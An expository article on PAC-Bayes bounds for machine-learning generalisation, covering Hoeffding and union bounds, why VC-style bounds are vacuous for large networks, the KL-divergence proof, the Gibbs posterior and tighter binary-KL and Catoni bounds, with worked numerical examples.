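# PAC-Bayes bounds on generalisation risk: what they guarantee and how tight they are in practice

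## What does a bound on generalisation risk have to do?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on how often a machine-learned predictor will be wrong on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the probability distributions over predictors used in the calculation. David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s, and they attracted much wider interest once researchers applied them to neural networks. They belong to statistical learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies when performance on a sample predicts performance on new data.

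### The setting

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, each in one of ten classes such as airplane, cat or truck. A predictor for this problem is a function f that takes an image x and returns a class y. A learning algorithm takes a training sample of n labelled examples and returns a predictor, usually by adjusting the weights of a model until it does well on the sample.

The theory assumes that all examples, both in the sample and in the future, are drawn independently from one probability distribution D over pairs of inputs and labels. D is unknown and can have any shape, but it must stay the same. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the example of an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest, where what it learned may be of no use.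 Every bound below has this limitation.

A loss function scores each prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The log loss applies to predictors that output probabilities, and it equals −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. (Logarithms here are natural, and their unit is the nat.) A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a log loss of log 10, about 2.3 nats, on every example, while one that gives the correct class 99% has a log loss of 0.01. Practitioners train on the log loss because gradient methods need a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, which the 0-1 loss does not. With two classes, a wrong prediction means that the correct label got a probability of at most one half, so the log loss is at least log 2 nats, or one bit. The log loss in bits is therefore never below the 0-1 loss, which is why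 Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use it as a stand-in for the error rate. However, the log loss has no upper bound, and the derivations below need one.

The true risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a new example from D. With the 0-1 loss, it is the error rate. The empirical risk r(f) is the average loss of f on the n training examples. We can compute r(f) from the sample but not R(f), so the problem is to use r(f) to draw conclusions about R(f).

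If we fix a predictor f before drawing the sample, its training error r(f) is an unbiased estimate of its true risk R(f). The estimate can be biased if we use the sample to choose f. Suppose a million predictors each label pictures as cat or dog by coin toss, so each has a true risk of 0.5. On 100 examples, a typical one gets about 50 wrong, but the luckiest gets only about 27 wrong. If we keep the predictor with the lowest training error, we will report a risk of about 0.27 when its true risk is 0.5.

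Training a neural network is a selection of this kind from a vastly larger pool. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network called Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, and then trained it again after replacing every label with a random class. With the true labels and no regularisation (no added technique to discourage overfitting), the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels it again reached 100% on the training images, so the empirical risk was zero in both runs, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, where blind guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a larger version of the network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels without any retuning.

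A useful bound has to be computable from the sample, and it has to exceed the true risk with high probability even though the predictor was chosen using the same sample. It also has to be small enough to be informative.

### One predictor, fixed in advance

The easy case is a single predictor f that does not depend on the sample. With the 0-1 loss, its n losses are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(f), and r(f) is their average. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, first published in 1963, bounded the probability that a sum of independent terms deviates from its mean by a given amount, using only the range of the terms. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the following argument.

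Take any t > 0 and look at the quantity exp(tn[R(f) − r(f)]), which becomes very large when the empirical risk is much too low. Because the examples are independent, its expectation is a product of n separate expectations, and because each loss lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(t²/8). The whole expectation is therefore at most exp(nt²/8). Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean, and here it gives

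P[R(f) − r(f) > s] ≤ exp(nt²/8 − nts).

The value of t is free, and t = 4s makes the right-hand side smallest, namely exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for s yields the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

R(f) ≤ r(f) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that the sample is unrepresentative enough to make the inequality fail. If many teams each drew their own sample and did this calculation with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get a false upper limit. With n = 10,000, the penalty added to the empirical risk is 0.012, and halving it takes four times as much data. For a loss with maximum C instead of 1, the penalty is C times as large.

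This bound also holds for a trained network if we compute r(f) on a test set of examples that played no part in the training. It does not hold if r(f) is the training error. In the coin-tossing example, the lucky predictor has an empirical risk of 0.27 on 100 examples, so the formula would add 0.12 and give an upper bound of 0.39 on the error rate, but the true rate is 0.5.

### The price of choosing

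The repair is to demand that the inequality hold for every predictor the algorithm could have returned. Let the class contain M predictors. For each one, the chance that its empirical risk is too low by more than s is at most exp(−2ns²). The chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of the M chances, M·exp(−2ns²), a step that goes by the name of the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M predictors at once,

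R(f) ≤ r(f) + √( log(M/δ) / (2n) ).

The inequality now holds for whichever predictor the algorithm picked, regardless of how it chose. Alquier calls log M "the price to pay" for learning which of M predictors is the best. In the coin-tossing example, the penalty rises from 0.12 to 0.29, and the certified limit of 0.56 is now correct but useless.

With more data the penalty is modest. For n = 10,000, M = one million and δ = 0.05, log(M/δ) is 16.8 and the penalty is about 0.029. Increasing M to a trillion raises the penalty only to 0.039, and lowering δ to one in a million while keeping M at one million raises it only to 0.037. These increases are small because the penalty depends on M and δ only through log(M/δ). The logarithm stops helping once log M is comparable to n, that is, once the number of candidate predictors is exponential in the number of examples.

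This is what "probably approximately correct" means. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined a class of concepts as learnable if some algorithm, for any concept in the class and any distribution of examples, produces a close approximation to the concept with high probability. Servedio explains that the result can only be approximately correct because no finite sample rules out every rare case, and only probably so because the sample may be unrepresentative. Valiant assumed that the true rule lies in the class, so some rule in the class has zero risk. He also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, because he wanted a theory of what machines can feasibly learn. Most later work on bounds, including PAC-Bayes, drops both the assumption and the time requirement but keeps the form of the guarantee, an upper limit on risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

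### Why counting fails for large networks

A computer stores each weight of a neural network in a finite number of bits, so the network has finitely many possible weight settings. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 32 million settings, so log M is about 22.2 million. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with n = 60,000 training examples, the penalty is √(22.2 million / 120,000), or about 13.6.

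An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 13.6 contains no information. Such a bound is called vacuous because, although true, it is no better than what we know without any data. On a ten-class problem, a bound of 95% on the error rate is also vacuous, since random guessing achieves 90%. So is a bound on the log loss above log 10, the loss from giving every class equal probability. Reducing the penalty for this network to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples. With 60,000 examples, a penalty of 0.1 allows only a class that about 1,700 bits can index, which is about fifty weights.

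Counting weight settings is crude because many settings classify every image identically. The older remedy is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which ignores such duplicates. For a class of two-label predictors, it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "positive if x is below some threshold" on the number line, but given two points, none can label the larger point positive and the smaller one negative, so the VC dimension is 1. A guarantee covering every member of a class and every distribution is possible exactly when the class's VC dimension is finite, and the sample size it requires grows in proportion to that dimension. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and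 Romeijn, 2026) mentions the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

Bounds based on the VC dimension are typically vacuous for neural networks. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that the largest VC dimension attainable with W weights in L layers grows, up to constant factors, like W·L·log W, which is about 140 million for a million weights in ten layers. Dziugaite and Roy note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so the bound falls below 1 only with about as many examples as weights. On MNIST, a first layer of 72 hidden units already has too many weights, some 56,000. Dziugaite and Roy also evaluated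 the best bounds of the time that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number, and found them vacuous too for networks trained in the usual way.

The random-label experiment shows that a sharper count would not help. Suppose a bound holds for every distribution and adds to the empirical risk a penalty that depends only on the class, n and δ. The bound must then hold for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Every predictor has a true risk of 0.9 on that distribution, but training finds weights with an empirical risk of zero, so the penalty must be at least 0.9. The penalty does not depend on the distribution, so it is also at least 0.9 when the labels are real. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class can match random labels, which is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks.

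Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the classical theorems remain true. They guarantee good performance even on the worst distribution for classes that are simple enough, and a network outside their reach may still do well on the distribution at hand. But the class-wide penalty cannot separate a network that learned from one that memorised, and it can even increase as generalisation improves. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports that the gap between training and test error can shrink as hidden units are added, while any measure that counts parameters grows.

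### Unequal shares

The way out begins with a freedom that the union bound leaves unused. The M failure probabilities have to add up to δ, but they do not have to be equal. Before seeing the data, give each predictor a weight P(f), with all the weights summing to 1, and allow it the share P(f)·δ of the total. The same derivation then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all f at once,

R(f) ≤ r(f) + √( (log(1/P(f)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

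Equal weights of 1/M bring back the log M of the ordinary bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. Unequal weights make the penalty depend on which predictor the algorithm returns. In the case with a million predictors and 10,000 examples, someone might put half the weight on one favourite and spread the rest over the others. The penalty then falls from 0.029 to 0.014 if the algorithm returns the favourite, and rises only to 0.0296 if it returns any other predictor. The bound holds either way. The class can even be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) says that bounds of this family depend on which hypotheses are likely, "rather than merely the size of the hypothesis space".

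PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to continuous classes, where any single setting of the weights would have a share of zero. They replace the single predictor with a probability distribution over predictors, called the posterior, and replace log M with the KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, a distribution fixed beforehand. Two networks with the same architecture, one trained on real labels and the other on random labels, can then receive different penalties.

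## How does a PAC-Bayes bound work, and why is it true?

With continuous weights, any single setting has probability zero, so its penalty log(1/P(f)) would be infinite. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore limits the average risk of a distribution over predictors.

### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The prior P is a probability distribution over predictors that we fix without looking at the sample. For a neural network, it is often a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution on each weight. The posterior Q is any distribution over predictors that we choose after seeing the sample. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but according to van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, the prior "need not have anything to do with prior beliefs" and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, describes the prior as a way to structure the set of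 predictors, for example by giving more weight to those with few non-zero parameters.

The Gibbs predictor draws a new f from the posterior Q for each input and returns f's prediction. Its true risk R(Q) is the average of R(f) over Q, and its empirical risk r(Q) is the average of r(f) over Q. If Q gives probability 0.9 to a predictor with a 10% error rate and probability 0.1 to one with a 50% error rate, the Gibbs predictor has a 14% error rate.

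The KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ log( Q(f)/P(f) ) ].

Here E_Q is the average over predictors drawn from Q, and for a continuous class Q(f) and P(f) are densities. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of predictors that has probability zero under P. It is not symmetric. If P gives two predictors even odds and Q gives them 90:10, the divergence is 0.37 nats, but if P and Q are swapped, it is 0.51 nats.

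Three cases come up repeatedly. If Q puts all its weight on one predictor f, the divergence is log(1/P(f)), the penalty from the previous section. If Q is the prior restricted to some set U of predictors and rescaled, the divergence is log(1/P(U)), so discarding half of the prior costs log 2, or 0.69 nats, regardless of how many predictors remain. The third case is a Gaussian on a network weight. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the posterior has mean m and standard deviation s, Alquier gives the formula

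KL = m²/(2σ²) + ½·[ s²/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/s²) ],

and with independent weights the costs add up. Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation costs 0.5 nats. Narrowing the distribution to a tenth of its width costs 1.8 nats even if the mean stays put, which comes to 1.8 million nats for a million weights. As s shrinks to zero, the cost grows without limit. This is why a continuous class forces us to work with distributions: the posterior has to keep some spread.

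The units in which we measure the weights do not affect the divergence. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, the divergence does not change if we apply the same invertible transformation to both prior and posterior.

### The bound

Fix a prior P, a confidence parameter δ and a number λ > 0, all before seeing the data, and take a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, the following holds for every posterior Q at once:

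R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) + λ·log(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

We can compute everything on the right-hand side from the sample. The first term is the training error of the Gibbs predictor, the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and the last two do not depend on Q. λ sets how much each nat of divergence adds to the bound. A smaller λ reduces that amount but increases the last term.

If A denotes KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ), the penalty is λA + 1/(8nλ), which is smallest at λ = 1/√(8nA), where it equals √(A/(2n)). This has the same form as the penalties in the previous section, with the KL divergence in place of log M. However, we can't use this λ directly, because it depends on A, which depends on the sample through the posterior, and λ has to be fixed before we see the sample. Alquier instead chooses a list of candidate values of λ in advance and applies the union bound to the list. With 100 candidates,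 log(1/δ) becomes log(100/δ), which adds 4.6 nats, and we may then use whichever candidate gives the smallest bound.

*How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) traces this version to a 2004 work by the statistician Olivier Catoni, but the theory is older. Guedj dates it to *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997), and McAllester built on their remarks. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) proved one bound for classes whose members can be listed and another for posteriors that are the prior restricted to a subset. The journal version (McAllester, 1999) presented such theorems as an alternative to the VC dimension for predictors with continuous parameters. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, also from 1999, extended the theory to arbitrary posteriors. The aim throughout was to let a learner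 use prior knowledge, as Bayesian methods do, while keeping a guarantee that holds even if that knowledge is wrong.

### The proof

Start with one predictor f that does not depend on the sample. The argument for Hoeffding's inequality in the previous section showed that the average of exp(tn[R(f) − r(f)]) over samples is at most exp(nt²/8), for any t > 0. Set t = 1/(nλ) and define

G(f) = [R(f) − r(f)]/λ − 1/(8nλ²).

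G(f) is large when the training error of f is much too low. With E_S for the average over all possible samples, the inequality becomes

E_S[ exp G(f) ] ≤ 1.

The proof uses the independence of the examples and the limits on the loss here and nowhere else.

Now average over the prior. Since the inequality holds for each f separately, it also holds on average for an f drawn from P. The order of the two averages does not matter, because the exponential is never negative and P is the same for every sample. So

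E_S[ W ] ≤ 1, where W = E_P[ exp G(f) ].

For each sample, W is a single number that measures how misleading the sample is across the whole class, with each predictor weighted by the prior. We cannot compute W because it depends on the unknown true risks, but we know its mean is at most 1.

By Markov's inequality, W ≥ 1/δ with probability at most δ, so log W ≤ log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument so far does not involve a posterior.

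The last step brings in the posterior through an inequality that goes by the name of the change of measure. For any distribution Q and any function G for which the averages exist,

E_Q[ G(f) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[ exp G(f) ].

To see why, rewrite the average over P as an average over Q by multiplying each term by P(f)/Q(f):

E_P[ exp G(f) ] ≥ E_Q[ exp( G(f) − log(Q(f)/P(f)) ) ].

The left side is at least as large as the right, because the two can differ only through predictors that Q leaves out, and these never contribute a negative amount to the left side. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the right side is at least E_Q[G(f)] − KL(Q‖P). The same bound therefore holds for the logarithm of the left side, and rearranging gives the claim. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved the stronger statement that,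 for bounded G, some Q makes the inequality an equality. Alquier notes that Solomon Kullback already knew this for finite classes.

To finish, put the pieces together. The average of G over Q is [R(Q) − r(Q)]/λ − 1/(8nλ²), and on the right log W is at most log(1/δ). Therefore

[R(Q) − r(Q)]/λ − 1/(8nλ²) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ),

and multiplying by λ gives the bound.

The bound covers all posteriors at once because the only probabilistic step in the proof is bounding W. Once a sample satisfies log W ≤ log(1/δ), the rest of the proof is algebra that holds for every Q, including one that an algorithm picked by searching the same sample for the lowest training error. Van Erven calls the result a continuous version of the union bound.

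The condition on W limits how much prior weight can fall on predictors that look much better on the sample than they are. For example, let n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.002, and let U be the set of predictors whose training error is at least 0.05 below their true risk. Each predictor in U has G(f) of at least 25 − 3.1 = 21.9, and exp(21.9) is about three billion. If W is at most 20, U can therefore hold at most about six billionths of the prior. A posterior entirely on U then has a KL divergence of at least 18.9 nats. At 18.9 nats, the penalty in the bound is 0.05, just enough to cover a gap of 0.05.

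Other proofs are similar. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, starts from the exponential of the squared gap, which removes λ from the bound but adds log n + 2 to the KL divergence. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses the Donsker-Varadhan lemma to separate the learned predictor from its data when bounding the average gap over samples. These average bounds do not guarantee that the gap is small for a single sample with probability 1 − δ.

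### Why the prior must not depend on the sample

If the prior depends on the sample, the proof fails where it exchanges the averages over samples and predictors. The inequality E_S[exp G(f)] ≤ 1 holds when f is fixed as the sample varies. With a sample-dependent prior, the proof cannot average over samples separately for each predictor, so the inequality no longer guarantees that the mean of W is at most 1.

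The coin-tossing predictors from the previous section show what can go wrong when the prior is chosen after seeing the results. If someone puts all the prior's weight on the luckiest of the million predictors and uses the same distribution as the posterior, the KL divergence is zero. With the best λ for that case, the formula then gives the same false limit of 0.39 as if the lucky predictor had been fixed in advance.

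The unequal shares of δ must also be fixed before seeing the sample. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, traces this restriction to Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a failure probability that does not depend on the sample. An unlucky choice of prior only loosens the bound, but adjusting the prior after seeing the sample invalidates it.

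The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on separate data, as it does in many of the tightest results. It may even depend on the data distribution D. Van Erven notes that, for a given rule for choosing the posterior, the prior that optimises the bound is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. We can't compute that average without knowing D, but it is useful in theoretical work.

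### Recovering the union bound

Take a class of M predictors and a uniform prior, P(f) = 1/M, and let the posterior put all its weight on the predictor f that the algorithm returned. The Gibbs predictor is then just f, and the KL divergence is log M whichever f it was. The bound becomes

R(f) ≤ r(f) + λ·log(M/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

Since log M is known in advance, so is the best λ, which is 1/√(8n·log(M/δ)). Substituting it gives a penalty of √(log(M/δ)/(2n)), the same as in the union bound.

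With unequal prior weights, no single λ suits every predictor. Van Erven shows that for a class whose members can be listed, we can fix a separate λ for each predictor beforehand without loosening the bound, and this recovers the unequal-shares bound. The lecture notes apply that bound to decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. They count 2^(2^d) trees of depth d, one for each way of labelling the 2^d leaves, and give these trees a total share of 1/2^(d+1), divided equally among them. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.024 for a tree of depth 3 and 0.19 for a tree of depth 10. A shallow tree therefore gets a much tighter bound than a deep one with the same training error, even though the class contains trees of every depth.

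A posterior that spreads its weight over several predictors can give a smaller penalty than the union bound. Suppose 1,000 of a million predictors have the same low training error on 10,000 examples. If the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, the KL divergence is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and the penalty is 0.029. If it spreads its weight evenly over the thousand, the divergence falls to log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, and the penalty to 0.022, provided λ was set in advance for that case. McAllester points out that the gain can be considerable when exponentially many models have similar error rates, as in mixtures of decision trees.

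### The posterior that minimises the bound

Since the bound holds for all posteriors, we can choose the one that makes it smallest. Only r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) depends on Q. Define

Q*(f) = P(f)·exp(−r(f)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_P[ exp(−r(f)/λ) ].

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the definition of KL(Q‖Q*) and multiplying by λ gives

r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) = λ·KL(Q‖Q*) − λ·log Z.

The last term does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖Q*) is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so Q* is the unique minimiser. Q* is called the Gibbs posterior, though the Gibbs predictor can use any posterior.

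The Gibbs posterior multiplies each predictor's prior weight by a factor that falls exponentially with its training error. Each additional mistake on the n training examples multiplies the weight by exp(−1/(nλ)). When λ is very large, the posterior stays close to the prior, and as λ approaches zero, it concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call λ the temperature, by analogy with statistical physics, where distributions of this form describe how particles occupy energy levels.

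Bayes' rule similarly multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a predictor assigns to all the observed labels together. For independent examples, the likelihood equals exp(−n·r(f)) when r(f) is the average log loss, so Bayes' rule gives the Gibbs posterior for the log loss with λ = 1/n. Other values of λ give a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power 1/(nλ).

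With λ = 1/n, as in Bayes' rule, the bound's last term is 1/8 for any number of examples, so the guarantee can never fall below 0.125. For the whole penalty to shrink as n grows, λ has to fall more slowly than 1/n, typically like 1/√n, which means responding more cautiously to the data than Bayes' rule does. The bound as stated does not cover the log loss, which has no upper limit. Guedj also reports a separate justification for tempering, from work by the statistician Peter Grünwald and colleagues showing that, when no predictor in the class matches the truth, a tempered posterior still concentrates on the best approximation, while the ordinary Bayesian posterior may not.

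A second difference is that a Bayesian probability statement is conditional on the prior and the model of the data, while the PAC-Bayes bound assumes independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1. A Gibbs posterior can use the 0-1 loss, which involves no model of how the labels arise. As McAllester puts it, the guarantee is "independent of any truth of the prior". A bad prior still loosens the bound, because the posterior must move far from it to reach good predictors.

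Z is an average over all settings of the weights, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. A common substitute is to minimise the bound over a simpler family of posteriors, such as Gaussians, which gives a slightly worse posterior but still a valid bound. McAllester proved that, under mild conditions on the loss and the prior, a simple posterior can come close to the best one for his version of the bound. This posterior is the prior restricted to predictors whose training error lies in a suitably chosen band of width 1/n.

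### An example with two predictors

Picard-Weibel and colleagues work through a minimal example with two predictors and a sample of n = 500. One predictor makes no mistakes on the sample, and the other is wrong on half of it. The prior gives each predictor a probability of 1/2. The other settings are λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

Each additional mistake multiplies a predictor's weight by exp(−0.2), about 0.82. The second predictor makes 250 mistakes, so its weight relative to the first is exp(−50), about 2 × 10⁻²². The Gibbs posterior puts practically all its weight on the perfect predictor, and the KL divergence is log 2.

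| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of the Gibbs predictor | 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0000 |
| λ·KL(Q‖P) | 0.01 × log 2 | 0.0069 |
| λ·log(1/δ) | 0.01 × log 20 | 0.0300 |
| 1/(8nλ) | 1/(8 × 500 × 0.01) | 0.0250 |
| Bound on the true risk | sum | 0.062 |

With probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample, the Gibbs predictor errs on at most 6.2% of new examples. The λ used here is close to the best value, 0.0082, which would give a bound of 6.1%. Choosing between the two predictors accounts for only 0.7 percentage points of the bound.

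A Gibbs predictor that used the uniform prior would have a training error of 0.25, which looks poor. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare this prior with one that puts all its weight on a single predictor with a training error of 0.1. The second prior is better on average, but the posterior cannot move away from it without an infinite KL divergence, so the bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.155. The uniform prior gives a better bound because it puts substantial weight on one very good predictor, and the posterior can discard the other predictor with a KL divergence of log 2 nats.

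Even so, these data support a much tighter limit than 0.062. A predictor with a true risk of 6.2% would get through 500 examples without a mistake in only about one in 10¹⁴ samples, whereas δ allows the bound to fail on one sample in twenty. The slack comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for losses as variable as coin tosses, although the losses of a predictor that is almost always right vary little. Bounds built on sharper inequalities take this low variance into account.

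## Which version of the bound gives the smallest number?

The sharper versions of the bound keep the prior, the posterior and the change of measure, but measure the gap between training error and true risk differently. For error rates, the best general-purpose version has no closed formula, so computing it takes a short numerical search. For losses that can take values between 0 and 1, versions that use the observed variance can give a much smaller bound.

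### A common recipe

As Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) show in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, most of the known bounds are instances of one inequality. Choose a convex function F(R, r) that measures how far the true risk R is from the training error r. With probability at least 1 − δ,

F(R(Q), r(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(ξ/δ),

where ξ is the average of exp F(R(f), r(f)) over samples and over the prior. The proof is the one in the previous section with F in place of G, and Jensen's inequality at the end to replace the average of F over the posterior by F of the averages. A steeper F turns the same right-hand side into a smaller gap, but it also increases ξ. The aim is a steep F with a small ξ.

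Each version of the bound below is calculated for 30,000 examples, a 2% training error for the Gibbs predictor, a KL divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.035.

### The square-root bound

The choice F = 2n(R − r)² leads to the bound that McAllester published in 1999. With today's constants it is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The square-root form of the bound has no λ to choose, but it includes the term log(2√n), which is 5.8 nats for 30,000 examples. In the test case, KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ) is 109.2 nats, so the penalty is √(109.2/60,000) = 0.043 and the bound is 0.063. McAllester's original constants would give 0.068.

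This form uses only the fact that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so its penalty would also be 0.043 at a training error of 50%, where that penalty is close to the best possible.

### Inverting the binary KL divergence

A gap of four percentage points is much stronger evidence against a predictor's training error when that error is 2% than when it is 50%. The binary KL divergence captures this. It is the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities r and R:

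kl(r‖R) = r·log(r/R) + (1 − r)·log((1 − r)/(1 − R)).

The binary KL divergence between error rates of 50% and 54.3% is 0.0037, and between 2% and 6.3% it is 0.021, nearly six times as much. The square-root bound treats the two gaps as equal because both are 4.3 percentage points.

With F = n·kl(r‖R), the recipe gives a bound that John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved in 2001 for the 0-1 loss. Andreas Maurer extended it in 2004 to all losses between 0 and 1 and showed that ξ is at most 2√n:

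kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / n.

In the test case, K is 109.2/30,000 = 0.00364. The true risk is unknown, but with probability at least 96.5% it is one of the values R for which kl(0.02‖R) is at most 0.00364. Since kl(0.02‖R) rises steadily as R increases from 0.02, the bound is the largest such value. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes that the bound has no closed formula, but repeatedly halving an interval finds it quickly. The divergence is 0.0019 at R = 0.03, which is too small, and 0.0063 at R = 0.04, which is too large. At 0.035 it is 0.0039, still slightly too large, and the search settles at 0.0344.

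For the same training error, KL divergence and confidence, the square-root form gives 6.3% and inversion gives 3.4%. Maurer's constant, 2√n, contributes little to the difference, because inversion with the older constant, n + 1, would give 3.47%.

The difference comes from the variance of the losses. When kl(r‖R) equals K, the gap R − r equals √(2vK), where v is the variance of a 0-1 loss with an error rate between r and R. The square-root form sets v to its largest possible value, 1/4. For error rates between 2% and 3.4%, v lies between 0.020 and 0.033, so the gap is about a third as large, 0.014 instead of 0.043.

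The two forms also improve at different rates with more data. The square-root penalty shrinks like 1/√n, so it halves to 0.021 if the sample grows fourfold to 120,000 examples and the KL divergence stays at 100 nats. With a training error of zero, inversion gives a bound of almost exactly K, which shrinks like 1/n apart from a slowly growing logarithm. This bound is 0.0036 at 30,000 examples, about a twelfth of the square-root bound, and 0.0009 at 120,000. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) describes how the gap between the bound and the training error is about K near zero training error and behaves increasingly like the square root of K as the error grows. The test case, with a training error of 2%, lies in between, and its gap falls from 0.014 to 0.0066 with the larger sample. Alquier points out that the 1/n regime matters for neural networks because they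 often classify their training data perfectly.

Pinsker's inequality says that kl(r‖R) is at least 2(R − r)², so inversion is never worse than the square-root form with the same constants.

### Catoni's bound and the choice of λ

Catoni's 2007 monograph contains a sharper bound than the one in the previous section. Write a = 1/(nλ), the exponent by which each additional training mistake lowers a predictor's weight in the Gibbs posterior. For a value of a fixed before seeing the data,

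R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−a·r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−a)).

This version of the bound has no log(2√n) term. In the test case, the best value of a is 0.54, which gives a bound of 0.0339, slightly less than inversion gives. But the best a depends on the training error and the KL divergence, which we do not know beforehand. The bound is 0.038 with a = 0.25 and 0.037 with a = 1.

As before, we can list candidate values of a and divide δ among them. Alquier recommends a list in which each candidate is e times the one before. For 30,000 examples the list has 11 entries, which adds log 11 = 2.4 nats, less than the 5.8 nats of log(2√n). However, the best entry on the list is not exactly the best a, and the resulting bound is 0.0347, no better than inversion.

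Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) remove the list in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* by using a form of Catoni's bound that holds for all values of λ at once, so they can pick the best one after seeing the data. Their bound has the term log(2 + √(2n)) in place of log(2√n), which saves about a third of a nat. They point out that the result is equivalent to inverting the binary KL divergence, but with a search over λ instead of R. In their comparison, this bound gave the tightest certificates.

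According to *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), the binary-KL and Catoni bounds are among the tightest known, and many others are loosened versions of them. Alquier reports that apparently no other convex function F gives a smaller bound on average than the binary KL divergence, apart from the log(2√n) term.

That term is therefore the main target for better constants. For a posterior on a single predictor, combining the unequal-shares argument with the binary KL divergence gives the Occam's razor bound, which doesn't contain the term. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) reports that Langford proved this bound cannot be improved without extra information, and tries to bring PAC-Bayes bounds closer to it. In the test case, removing the term would lower the bound from 0.0344 to 0.0339. With 30 examples the term adds 0.08 to K, so it matters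 mainly for small samples.

### Closed formulas and their use in training

If inversion is the best way to compute the final number, closed formulas still have a use in training, where gradient descent has to lower the bound by adjusting the posterior. They come from replacing kl(r‖R) with something smaller that we can solve for R. A refined Pinsker inequality, kl(r‖R) ≥ (R − r)²/(2R), is better than the ordinary one when R is below 1/4. It gives

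R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + K + √(2·r(Q)·K + K²),

which is 0.0362 in the test case. The same inequality also leads to a bound by Thiemann and colleagues with an adjustable parameter, which is convenient to minimise and has the same value when the parameter is at its best.

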